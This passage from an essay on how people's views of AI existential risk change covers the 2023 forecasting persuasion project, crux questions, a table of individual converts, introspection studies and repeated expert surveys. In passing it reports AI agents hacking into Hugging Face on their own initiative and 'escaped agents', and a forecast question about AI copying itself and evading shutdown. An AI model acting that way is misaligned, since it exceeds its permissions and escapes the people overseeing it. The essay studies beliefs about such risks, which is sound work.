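The participants argued on a private forum during April and May 2023. Every two weeks, each of them also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers also asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI risk and invited them to three question sessions with specialists. If listening carefully to the case for concern were enough to persuade people, the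 sceptics should have changed their views a lot.

Their median went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%.

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.88 percentage points, or by about 20%. In log-odds, it shrank from 5.81 to 5.34, or by only about 8%. This means the concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end.

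Even that modest change had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that, after the release of GPT-4, the public and governments were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. One of these three cut a forecast from 60% to 30%. Another concerned participant had learned that early humans were less to blame for the extinction of related species than he or she had assumed. Someone else had come to think that AI might take control without killing everyone, partly because of the forum discussions.

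Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typing error. One doubled a forecast of 0.1%, partly because of hearing how worried Hinton and other developers were. Another became more worried after talking about instrumental convergence, but later decided that regulation would slow AI down and ended with a lower forecast than at the start. The project had no comparison group that followed the news without taking part, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from that of the spring's events.

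### Nobody changed camp

Rosenberg and colleagues list each participant's first and last forecasts. The least worried member of the concerned group went from 4% to 2.4%, and the most worried sceptic went from 3% to 2%. At both dates, every concerned participant gave a higher probability than every sceptic. If the line between the camps were drawn at 3.5%, the fall from 4% to 2.4% would count as changing sides, but the change was small and the person gave no reason for it.

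Zero crossings among 22 people does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose each participant had the same chance r of crossing during the eight weeks, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no crossings is then

(1 − r)²²

which falls to 5% when r is 1 − 0.05^(1/22), or 12.7%. With 95% confidence, the rate was therefore below about 13%. For one direction alone there are only 11 people, and the limit rises to about 24%. Counting the move from 4% to 2.4% as a crossing would put the limit for all 22 at about 20%.

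These limits are too loose to rule out frequent changes of camp over longer periods. A person with a 12.7% chance of crossing in every eight-week period would have a 59% chance of crossing at least once in a year. The participants also talked to one another, which makes their decisions less independent than the calculation assumes.

The organisers sought participants who held firm views and could defend them, which probably made changes of side rarer than elsewhere. This excluded most undecided people, whom an argument is most likely to persuade. The same choice may have exaggerated the small convergence. Extreme forecasts are partly due to chance, so people selected for them tend to give more moderate forecasts when asked again.

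The sceptics also had a mathematical reason to expect little movement. A consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 10%, because 1% of 10% is 0.1%. During the project, one sceptic used this reasoning to conclude that their own forecast must be too low, since they saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards. By the end, this person had moved from one in a hundred million to one in a million, the largest deliberate change in log-odds in the study, but was still among the least worried.

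### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The first was that people had not engaged with or understood the other side. When they asked all participants for both groups' best arguments, most of the answers matched what the other side had written about itself. For example, concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing every human would be very hard, and the sceptics could explain why AI companies have an incentive to be careless.

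But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the concerned group's list began with the claim that humanity survives only if many things go right, and that the sceptics' version of that list had nothing like it. Three of the 11 concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people on each side said that the other side had misunderstood them. The report variously calls its evidence against this explanation "moderate" and "strong". "Moderate" is fairer, since a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

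### What events before 2030 could settle

The next possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen in the near future. If so, they could agree to wait and see. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into questions, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about the risk if it happened.

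The organisers then measured how much each person would expect to learn from the answer. Let p be someone's probability of catastrophe and c the chance that the event happens. Let p₁ be the person's probability of catastrophe if it does happen, and p₀ the probability if it doesn't. The value of information is

c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), a quantity that grows as the new probability q moves away from the old one. Dividing the result by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens turns it into a percentage.

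The report gives an example of someone who puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happened, this person would raise their estimate of the risk to 28%; otherwise they would lower it to 15.7%. Learning the answer would be worth about 2% as much as knowing the final outcome with certainty, which is close to the value of the best questions for the concerned group.

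In both groups, the median person expected to learn nothing about AI risk from the answers to several popular questions in public debate, including whether American economic growth will average 4% a year and whether the government will require companies to test AI before release.

The question whose answer would most narrow the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median sceptic put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

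The report gives the example of a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If testers found the abilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would hardly move, widening the gap between them. If testers found nothing, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4%. Both thought this second result more likely, so they could expect the gap to shrink, but only by about 5%.

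Some events would push people in opposite directions. One concerned participant would drop from 60% to 3% if testers found these abilities, reasoning that an AI willing to reveal them was probably on our side. Participants also disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no connection. One concerned participant would go from 30% to 60%, reasoning that AI able to transform the economy is also likely to be dangerous. Another would fall from 10% to 1%, believing that such growth would show people had learned to control powerful AI.

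Events in 2026 came close to satisfying another of the project's questions, whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. The question's rules count hacking on the system's own initiative as seeking power, and OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face. A judge would still have to decide whether the company's response amounted to disabling the system. Even a clear yes would have raised the median sceptic's 2023 risk estimate only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

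However, people may not react as they predict. The concerned participants mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several later lowered their forecasts because of policy. Their answers also depended on how long they thought about a question. After about ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two deadly AI incidents, the second larger than the first, would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour on much the same question, the median answer was 17%, which was lower than the group's initial forecast.

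### Agreement about AI, disagreement about when

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable for most people.

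The two groups differed about the timing. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of one of these outcomes before 2100, and the sceptics gave 7.6%. For the period from 2200 to 3023, the concerned group gave 1% and the sceptics 20%. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also saw a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI but not use it widely.

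Timing does not explain everything, because part of this agreement comes from asking about a wider set of disasters. The median probability that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100 was 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the sceptics. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned said 32% and the sceptics 1%, so the dispute does not depend on whether a few people would survive in remote places.

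### Must everything go wrong, or only one thing?

The last explanation is that the groups differ in habits of thought that go beyond AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

One concerned participant said the two camps differ in what they treat as the default. This could put two people in opposite camps even if they agreed about every step. Suppose the future of AI depends on five independent steps, each with a 30% chance of going wrong. If catastrophe requires all five to go wrong, its probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If a single failure is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

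Readers of the institute's summary argued about which habit deserves more trust. One suggested that the concerned group has to rely on theory because it is predicting something that has never happened. Another replied that this does not make long arguments more reliable, and that an argument that fails to persuade good forecasters probably isn't strong enough. The same reader thought that people in AI safety had more reason to be biased, because if they are right, their work is among the most important in history.

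That reply is weaker because nobody has shown that superforecasters are good at this kind of question. Their record comes mainly from forecasting political events up to two years away, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anybody can forecast technology well over many decades.

### Each side would listen to its own

Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's own estimate would move to 1%, and if not, to 0.02%.

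The equivalent question for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. A yes would cut the group's median to 6%, while a no would leave it at about 32%. Two of the five, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, have shown no sign so far of halving their estimates and were still warning of the danger in 2026.

Each group gave the other's authorities less weight than its own. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not change their forecast at all if those researchers changed their minds. One explained that if the researchers could not convince them now, a change in the researchers' views would not necessarily be a reason to follow. The concerned would pay some attention to superforecasters, but less than to their own experts. Participants may have been deferring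 to their peers, or they may have assumed that a trusted colleague would change only in response to good evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. One sceptic openly deferred, doubling a very low forecast because most other people's were higher.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

One of the tournament's AI questions has a clear answer. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in 2035. The experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

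This seems to be part of a pattern. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up found both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred. The figure is second-hand, and the page gets the year of the tournament wrong, so it deserves less weight than the olympiad forecasts.

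The sceptics underestimated AI progress, which should worry them somewhat, since many of them based their view on dangerous AI being far away. But this doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, and the speed of progress surprised the experts too.

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking the same people about extinction again now that they have seen these results, so it is unknown whether the superforecasters who missed the progress in mathematics have become more worried. The sceptics' favourite crux can be resolved only if somebody surveys them in 2030.

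### Interviews with AI researchers

The participants in both experiments had agreed to spend weeks or months on forecasting. In 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, held much shorter interviews with about 100 AI researchers, who were less likely to have a settled opinion. Gates found most of them through papers at leading machine-learning conferences and presented the main arguments for AI risk to them. When Gates contacted them again some months later, about half said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

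This may be consistent with the 2023 project, where 80 hours of work barely moved the typical sceptic, because a lasting effect can be much smaller than a change of camp and can include greater confidence in an old view. The 2023 participants were also persuadable by a similarly generous standard, since 15 of the 22 finished with a different forecast, not counting the typing error.

People's reports of changing their minds are also hard to interpret. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such collaborations whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many developed a more nuanced view of the problem.

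Researchers who agree to talk about the future of AI may be more curious about it than those who ignore the invitation, and some may have wanted to please an interviewer who followed up with them. Gates had no comparison group of researchers who were never interviewed, and many of the interviewees would have heard more about AI risk in the following months anyway.

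## What prompted the changes

In those experiments, weeks of organised argument persuaded almost nobody to change camp. Elsewhere, some people did change their minds, and most of them gave a reason. The table below compares their cases, many of which are partial shifts. It omits Yann LeCun, Quintin Pope, Nora Belrose and the founders of Mechanize because no dated statements show that their views changed.

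| Person | Direction | What changed | Stated trigger | Time taken | Cost or gain | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) | Concern | Belief that a superintelligence would do what is right | An argument failed | About five years | Lost standing with AI builders | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2023) | Concern | Belief that brains are more powerful than digital models | Comparing how the two share knowledge | Not stated | Left a senior post at 75 | Yes |
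| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | Concern | Timelines | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Several months | Distress about his life's work | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio (2026) | Optimism | Hope of a technical solution | Research on Scientist AI | About a year | Runs the organisation developing it | So far |
| Vitalik Buterin (2025) | Concern | Policy | Possibility of human-level AI within three years | About 14 months | None known | So far |
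| Alex Turner (2022–24) | Optimism | Belief in several arguments for doom | Arguments failed | About two years | None known | In part |
| Alex Turner (2026) | Concern | Policy, and probably his risk estimate | Conduct of AI agents and companies | At most two and a half years | None known | Too recent |
| Nick Bostrom (2026) | Optimism | Emphasis, perhaps values | None; he describes no shift | Unclear | None known | Too recent |
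| Noah Smith (2026) | Concern | Belief that language models can only talk | Models that write and run code | At most three years | None known | Too recent |
| Fernando Borretti (2026) | Concern | Beliefs about jobs, alignment and control | Many small observations | Gradual | None known | Too recent |
| Forum writer (5% to 1%) | Optimism | Probability | Slower progress, spread-out revenue, public dislike of AI | About two years | None known | Unknown |
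| Forum writer (3.38% to 17.42%) | Concern | Probability | Mostly a new method of calculation | One year | None known | Too recent |
| Sarah Constantin (2024) | Concern, slightly | Belief that the industry would not build human-level AI | Investors funded robots and unorthodox plans | About a year | None known | Unknown |
| Dylan Matthews (2026) | Concern | Trust in mainstream institutions | Worried forecasters were right about AI's growth | At most 11 years | Works for a funder of AI safety | So far |
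| Programmer (2026) | Concern, from uncertainty | Confidence that companies can control AI | Hugging Face break-in and better coding models | Three months | Plans to join protests | Too recent |
| Jacob Coxon (2026) | Concern | Urgency, and confidence in governments and companies | Faster progress and escaped agents | At most three years | Gave up Anthropic equity; became famous | Too recent |
| Zack Korman | Optimism | Probability | Expects security failures to give warning | At most ten years | None known | So far |

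### Different triggers for concern and for optimism

Surprising AI systems mostly changed people's timelines or their idea of what AI can do. Incidents changed their confidence in the companies. A failed argument can make someone more or less worried, depending on what it supported. Yudkowsky lost a reason to think superintelligence would be safe, while Turner lost some reasons to think it would be dangerous. Only Bengio cites a technical solution. Bostrom is the only person whose values may have changed, and he doesn't confirm it. The forum writer whose estimate rose to 17.42% is the only one who mainly changed his method of calculation.

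New systems or incidents were a main reason in six of the 12 moves towards concern (Bengio in 2023, Turner in 2026, Smith, Borretti, the programmer and Coxon) and in none of the five moves towards optimism. If triggers had nothing to do with direction, the probability that all six would fall among the 12 is

C(12, 6)/C(17, 6) = 924/12,376

or about 7.5%. Borretti is a doubtful member of the group, because he describes many small observations, and without him the figure is 12.8%. The calculation also treats the rows as independent and randomly chosen. In fact Bengio and Turner appear twice, and a dramatic story is more likely to become public. So the table gives only a hint that the triggers differ.

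People who grow calmer about AI risk will often have no single event to point to, partly because a quiet year lowers an estimate only slightly. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly over the decade. After one quiet year, the chance of catastrophe in the remaining nine is 0.09/0.99, or 9.1%. Few people would write an essay about a change that small, whereas a break-in or a startling model might double the estimate in a day. Since expected rises and falls must balance, someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should expect many small falls and an occasional large rise.

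### How one model can alarm some people and reassure others

A capable model that does what people ask is evidence that human-level AI is close. It is also some evidence that developers can align such AI. Whether a person's estimate of risk goes up or down depends partly on what they expected beforehand.

Two people can draw the same lessons from a new AI model and change their risk estimates in opposite directions. Suppose risk is the chance that superintelligence arrives soon multiplied by the chance that it is misaligned. Both people put the chance of misalignment at 50%, but one gives early arrival a 20% chance and the other gives it 90%. After the model appears, both multiply their odds of early arrival by four and lower their chance of misalignment to 35%. The first person's risk estimate rises from 10% to 17.5%, because their chance of early arrival rises to 50%. The second person's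 falls from 45% to 34%, because they already thought early arrival likely, and their chance of it rises only to 97%.

Bengio was in roughly the first position before ChatGPT. Early language models reassured Borretti, but their successors did not. *My AI vibes are shifting*, the forum post that reports a fall from 5% to 1%, leaves open what such models imply, because training on human text seemed to bring AI closer to human wishes, but training a model to make errors in code could also misalign it in many other ways. *Monday AI Radar 19*, an online newsletter, reports surprising progress on alignment and alarming progress towards AI that finds and exploits security flaws by itself.

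An AI model's obedience can be dangerous. In Smith's worst scenario, a terrorist removes a model's safeguards and then needs it to follow orders. In Bengio's formula, obedience is a reason to lower C, the chance of dangerous misalignment, but it may also be a reason to raise B, the chance that somebody deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe.

### Do people know why they changed their minds?

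After Smith published *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) on 13 February 2026, readers asked why he had become gloomier. Two months earlier, in *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025), he had written that the effects of a godlike AI seemed, at first sight, impossible to know. He answered in Noahpinion that he was in a bad mood, with his rabbit ill, and that coding models had arrived. He also said he had always expected something to supersede humanity, so the February post differed only in tone. That post opens with the rabbit, though there it has bitten his finger. Few writers separate two such reasons so frankly, but they are compatible, since his mood explains his tone and the coding models explain his beliefs.

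Psychologists have reason to doubt such explanations. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

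Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a judgement by picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. Such explanations are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. ChatGPT was both, so Bengio's explanation is the kind most likely to be correct. But he might have given the same explanation if something less obvious, such as a colleague's alarm, had influenced him more. The paper also cites experiments in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, but persistently denied that the others had affected them.

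People can also get cause and effect the wrong way round. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, and they said these had made them like him less. In fact, their dislike of him had made his accent and appearance seem worse.

Something similar could have happened to Borretti. He complains that AI has filled blogs and newspapers with "slop", narrowed programmers' conversation and left them with little worth learning. He presents this as evidence that people will hand over control, but it also gave him reason to dislike AI, which could have made the arguments for danger seem stronger. His earlier optimism had an emotional source. He grew up during what he calls the great stagnation, and AI made the future he had read about as a teenager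 feel within reach. That explains why he wanted AI to succeed, but it isn't evidence that AI would be safe.

Some people don't notice that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman on busing, the policy of transporting pupils between districts to integrate schools by race. Small groups of high school students who agreed about busing discussed it with another student, who was secretly working for the experimenters and argued the other side. Most of those who had supported busing turned against it. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, these students remembered opposing busing from the start. No one in the experiment said that the discussion had changed their view. Such people wouldn't write an essay about changing their minds, so a table of stated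 reasons leaves them out.

### Criticism of Nisbett and Wilson, and better evidence

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some people may have denied the real cause to avoid looking foolish, and that their experiments did not show that people can never be accurate. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a person who overlooked the effect of position may still have described their deliberation correctly. Similarly, Smith may be right about which argument persuaded him without knowing why it seemed so strong to him that winter.

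More recent experiments suggest that people have more insight into their own choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 participants. In three of them, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, each described by nine features, and then reported how much each feature had mattered. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Other people who saw the same choices described the choosers' decision process less accurately, which suggests that the choosers weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

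However, those participants were describing choices they had just made between features the researchers had listed for them. Yudkowsky was explaining a change that took about five years, and he wrote about it six years after it ended. The results therefore give more support for trusting a reason someone writes down the same week than one they reconstruct later.

The reasons given in *My AI vibes are shifting* probably aren't strong enough to explain the whole fall in risk that the writer reports. It lists 11 considerations: five point to less risk, three point to more, and three are unclear. Even if the three that point to more risk counted for nothing, the five that point to less would each have to divide the odds by about 1.4 to produce the reported fall. Two of those five concern the same fact, that revenue is spread among many companies. A third, that people have often wrongly predicted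 the end of the world, was just as true two years earlier.

Researchers could get better evidence by asking several hundred people, before the next major model is released, what they expect it to do and how each possible result would change their p(doom), then questioning them again after the release. If someone said in advance that a certain result would alarm them, and their estimate rose when it happened, their explanation for the change would be much more credible. Researchers could also give a randomly chosen half of the group early access to the model. Differences between the halves would show the effect of using it, apart from the effect of headlines and worried colleagues.

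### Does learning about AI risk cause concern?

If the arguments themselves change minds, people who know them should be more worried. Field tested this in his survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom he found through papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

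Field suggests that much of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, more than from disagreement with it. But worry could also lead people to read about AI safety, and someone who finds the first argument they meet weak is unlikely to learn the vocabulary. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was also only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

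The survey also included AI safety researchers, who know the terms from their job and probably chose the job because they were worried. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered these questions. Their average on the statement about turning AI off is too low for any of the seven to have agreed with it. Suppose that 20 people know "scalable oversight", including these seven. If the other 13 agree with the statement at the same 41% rate as people who don't know the term, the rate for all 20 is about 27%. More than half the gap between 41% and 15% would then appear even if learning the term had no effect on anyone.

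Field ran a small randomised experiment, which avoids this problem. He assigned each expert one of four short readings: a summary of alignment fears by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that did not mention human-level AI or extinction. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

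Field thinks this may show how firmly people hold their views, but the experiment was too small to establish this. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, a comparison of two texts would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, and a few minutes of reading would rarely have so large an effect. Neither the experiment nor the much longer discussions in the 2023 forecasting project support the idea that a brief explanation would turn most sceptics into worriers, though the experiment doesn't show that arguments are useless.

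### Do converts persuade other people?

A convert might persuade people whom ordinary advocates can't. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues tested this idea on genetically modified (GM) crops in *Conversion messages and attitude change* (2019). They showed 727 American adults one of three videos of Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who had opposed the crops and later championed them. In the first video, he argued for GM crops. In the second, he also listed his old beliefs and called them myths. In the third, he added that he had come to see his opposition as unscientific and inconsistent with his respect for climate science, and had then read the research.

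Learning that Lynas had changed his mind made viewers rate his arguments as stronger, by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale in both conversion videos, but did not make him seem significantly more credible. Viewers who rated the arguments higher were also more favourable to GM crops. Lyons and colleagues multiply these two relationships to get an indirect effect of 0.15 on their attitude scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The fuller explanation worked no better than the brief one by this measure.

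The Annenberg Public Policy Center, where Lyons had worked, quotes him as saying that the conversion message was more effective than a straightforward argument. That overstates the results. The part of the effect that did not come through argument strength was slightly negative, but not significantly. Adding the parts gives a total effect of about 0.08 for the brief conversion and 0.13 for the full one, or between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation.

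The participants also answered the questions about GM crops before they rated the arguments. Some may have rated an argument highly because they already agreed with its conclusion, just as the students judged the teacher's accent by how much they liked him. Of those who saw the first video, 54% said that Lynas had changed his mind, although he had not mentioned it. If they believed that, they saw a convert where the researchers intended an ordinary advocate, which weakened the comparison between the two.

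These results may not apply to AI. Fewer than one in five participants considered genetic modification very important. Lynas had also moved towards accepting a technology, whereas Hinton and Bengio moved towards fearing one, and Lyons and colleagues warn that the direction may matter. Their videos didn't show a speaker giving up something as valuable as Coxon's shares, so the finding about credibility may not apply to a costly resignation.

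Field's experiment tested arguments about AI but did not vary whether the author was a convert. In the 2023 forecasting project, one sceptic grew more worried partly because Hinton was worried, but may have been responding to Hinton's expertise rather than his change of mind. To separate the two, an experimenter could show everyone the same argument by Hinton, tell a random half that he used to believe the opposite, and ask both halves about the risk again several months later.

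## How often people change camps

The 17 changes in the last section's table can't show how common such changes are. To calculate a rate, a researcher needs a group chosen in advance, a threshold that separates the camps, and answers from the same people at the start and end of a fixed period.

No published study appears to have all four for a large group over a year or more. The 2023 forecasting project had all four for 22 people over eight weeks, which was only enough to show that the rate of switching was below about 13%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people twice, but on the same evening. The larger and longer studies either surveyed different people each time or repeated a question that wasn't about catastrophe.

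### Where to draw the line

Sorting people into camps with a questionnaire is hard because many of them are both hopeful and afraid. Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought AI able to outdo people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly. Nearly half of these people still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Roughly a third of all respondents were therefore optimists by one question and could count as pessimists by the other.

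The count also depends on where the line between the camps is drawn. The median researcher in 2023 put the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. If that were the threshold, moving from 4% to 6% would count as changing camps, but moving from 6% to 60% would not. One remedy is to leave a gap, for example by calling people optimists below 2%, pessimists above 10% and undecided in between, and to count only those who cross the whole gap as converts. The camps also differ over policy, so a full test would also have to cover people's policy views.

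### Gross and net switching

Suppose 500 researchers are optimists and 500 are pessimists, and 5% of each camp switches within a year. Gross switching, which counts everyone who changes camp, is 50 people, or 5%. Net switching, which counts only the change in each camp's size, is zero because 25 people moved each way.

Two surveys of this group, each with a fresh sample, would both show an even split. The results would be the same if nobody had switched sides or if all 1,000 people had.

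A camp's share of the field can also change even if nobody switches. If 400 of 1,000 researchers are pessimists and 500 newcomers join, including 300 pessimists, the pessimists' share rises from 40% to 47%. AI research has grown quickly, so newcomers could account for part of any change between surveys several years apart.

### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has run its survey four times. It published the latest results in September 2026, but researchers answered the survey in December 2024, before the agent break-ins and resignations of 2026. The sample sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the forecasts come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

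| Answers collected | Respondents | Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | by 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | by 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | by 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | by 2042 |

The forecast date moved 19 years closer in about eight years. Twelve of those 19 years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a 14-month period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says one strength of repeated surveys is that they can capture how experts respond to such events. The surveys can show how experts respond as a group, but not whether most researchers changed their forecasts a little or a few changed theirs a lot.

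The 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), used mostly the same questions as before but drew its respondents from a different set of conferences and journals. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it sampled.

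The wording of a question can make a bigger difference to forecasts than eight years of progress. In the latest survey, respondents gave an even chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2098. They gave the same chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply by 2042, 56 years earlier, although the two questions sound alike.

The evidence of a change in the perceived risk is weaker. Between 2023 and 2024, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one round number to the next. According to Portfolio, 51% of the 2024 respondents, across three versions of the question, gave at least 10%. In 2023 the share was between a third and a half, depending on the question. If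 it was 48% for a comparable question, a rise of three percentage points would have been enough to double the median. One version of the question had already produced a median of 10% in an earlier survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

Researchers' timelines and risk estimates can also change independently. The general question about extinction has no deadline, so researchers who came to expect powerful AI in 2042 instead of 2061 did not have to change their answer to it.

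### Studies that returned to the same people

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Of the 84 who replied, 49 had usable answers to the same question in both years. As a group, these 49 moved their forecast for when machines would outdo people at every task from 2062 to 2076.

A new sample of researchers gave a date of 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated from the full 2016 survey. Comparing the two samples therefore suggested that forecasts had barely changed, while the people who answered twice may have moved theirs by 14 years. With only 49 such people, a change of that size could easily be chance. The new sample was also forecasting a milestone that is easier to reach, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person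 paid to do them.

This study can't show how often people change camps either. Zhang and colleagues asked how likely an extremely bad outcome was, and the median answer was 2%, but they combined the answers of returning and new respondents.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest panel of this kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who make monthly forecasts. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. In April and May 2026, about nine months after the panel's first survey, the institute repeated a question from that survey for the first time. The question was how important AI would be to society by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10.

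The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average forecast rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About 26% of participants moved more than one level from their old forecast, 15% up and 11% down. The averages don't show most of this movement because the rises and falls largely cancel out.

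But an important technology can be good or bad, so a person who raised AI from level 8 to level 10 might have been thinking of cures for all diseases or of human extinction. In the same survey, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, so many of those who raised their forecasts may have been hopeful.

The panel's next survey did ask about catastrophe, including the chance that AI directly causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If the institute asks the same people that question again in a year or two, it could calculate the first useful rate of switching. But if most answers are close to 2%, a threshold of 10% would put nearly everyone in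 the optimist camp at the start, leaving few pessimists to follow.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, but it counted any loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. A loss of that size could leave humanity's prospects intact, so the experts' ratings don't separate optimists from pessimists.

The closest evidence on the general public is from *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which questioned 114 people again after more than a year. Their positive and negative attitudes to AI had both declined, although they felt more dependent on it. These were general attitudes, not beliefs about extinction, but the result still shows a difficulty in counting switches, because people whose hopes and fears both fade haven't moved towards either camp.

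### One evening at Harvard

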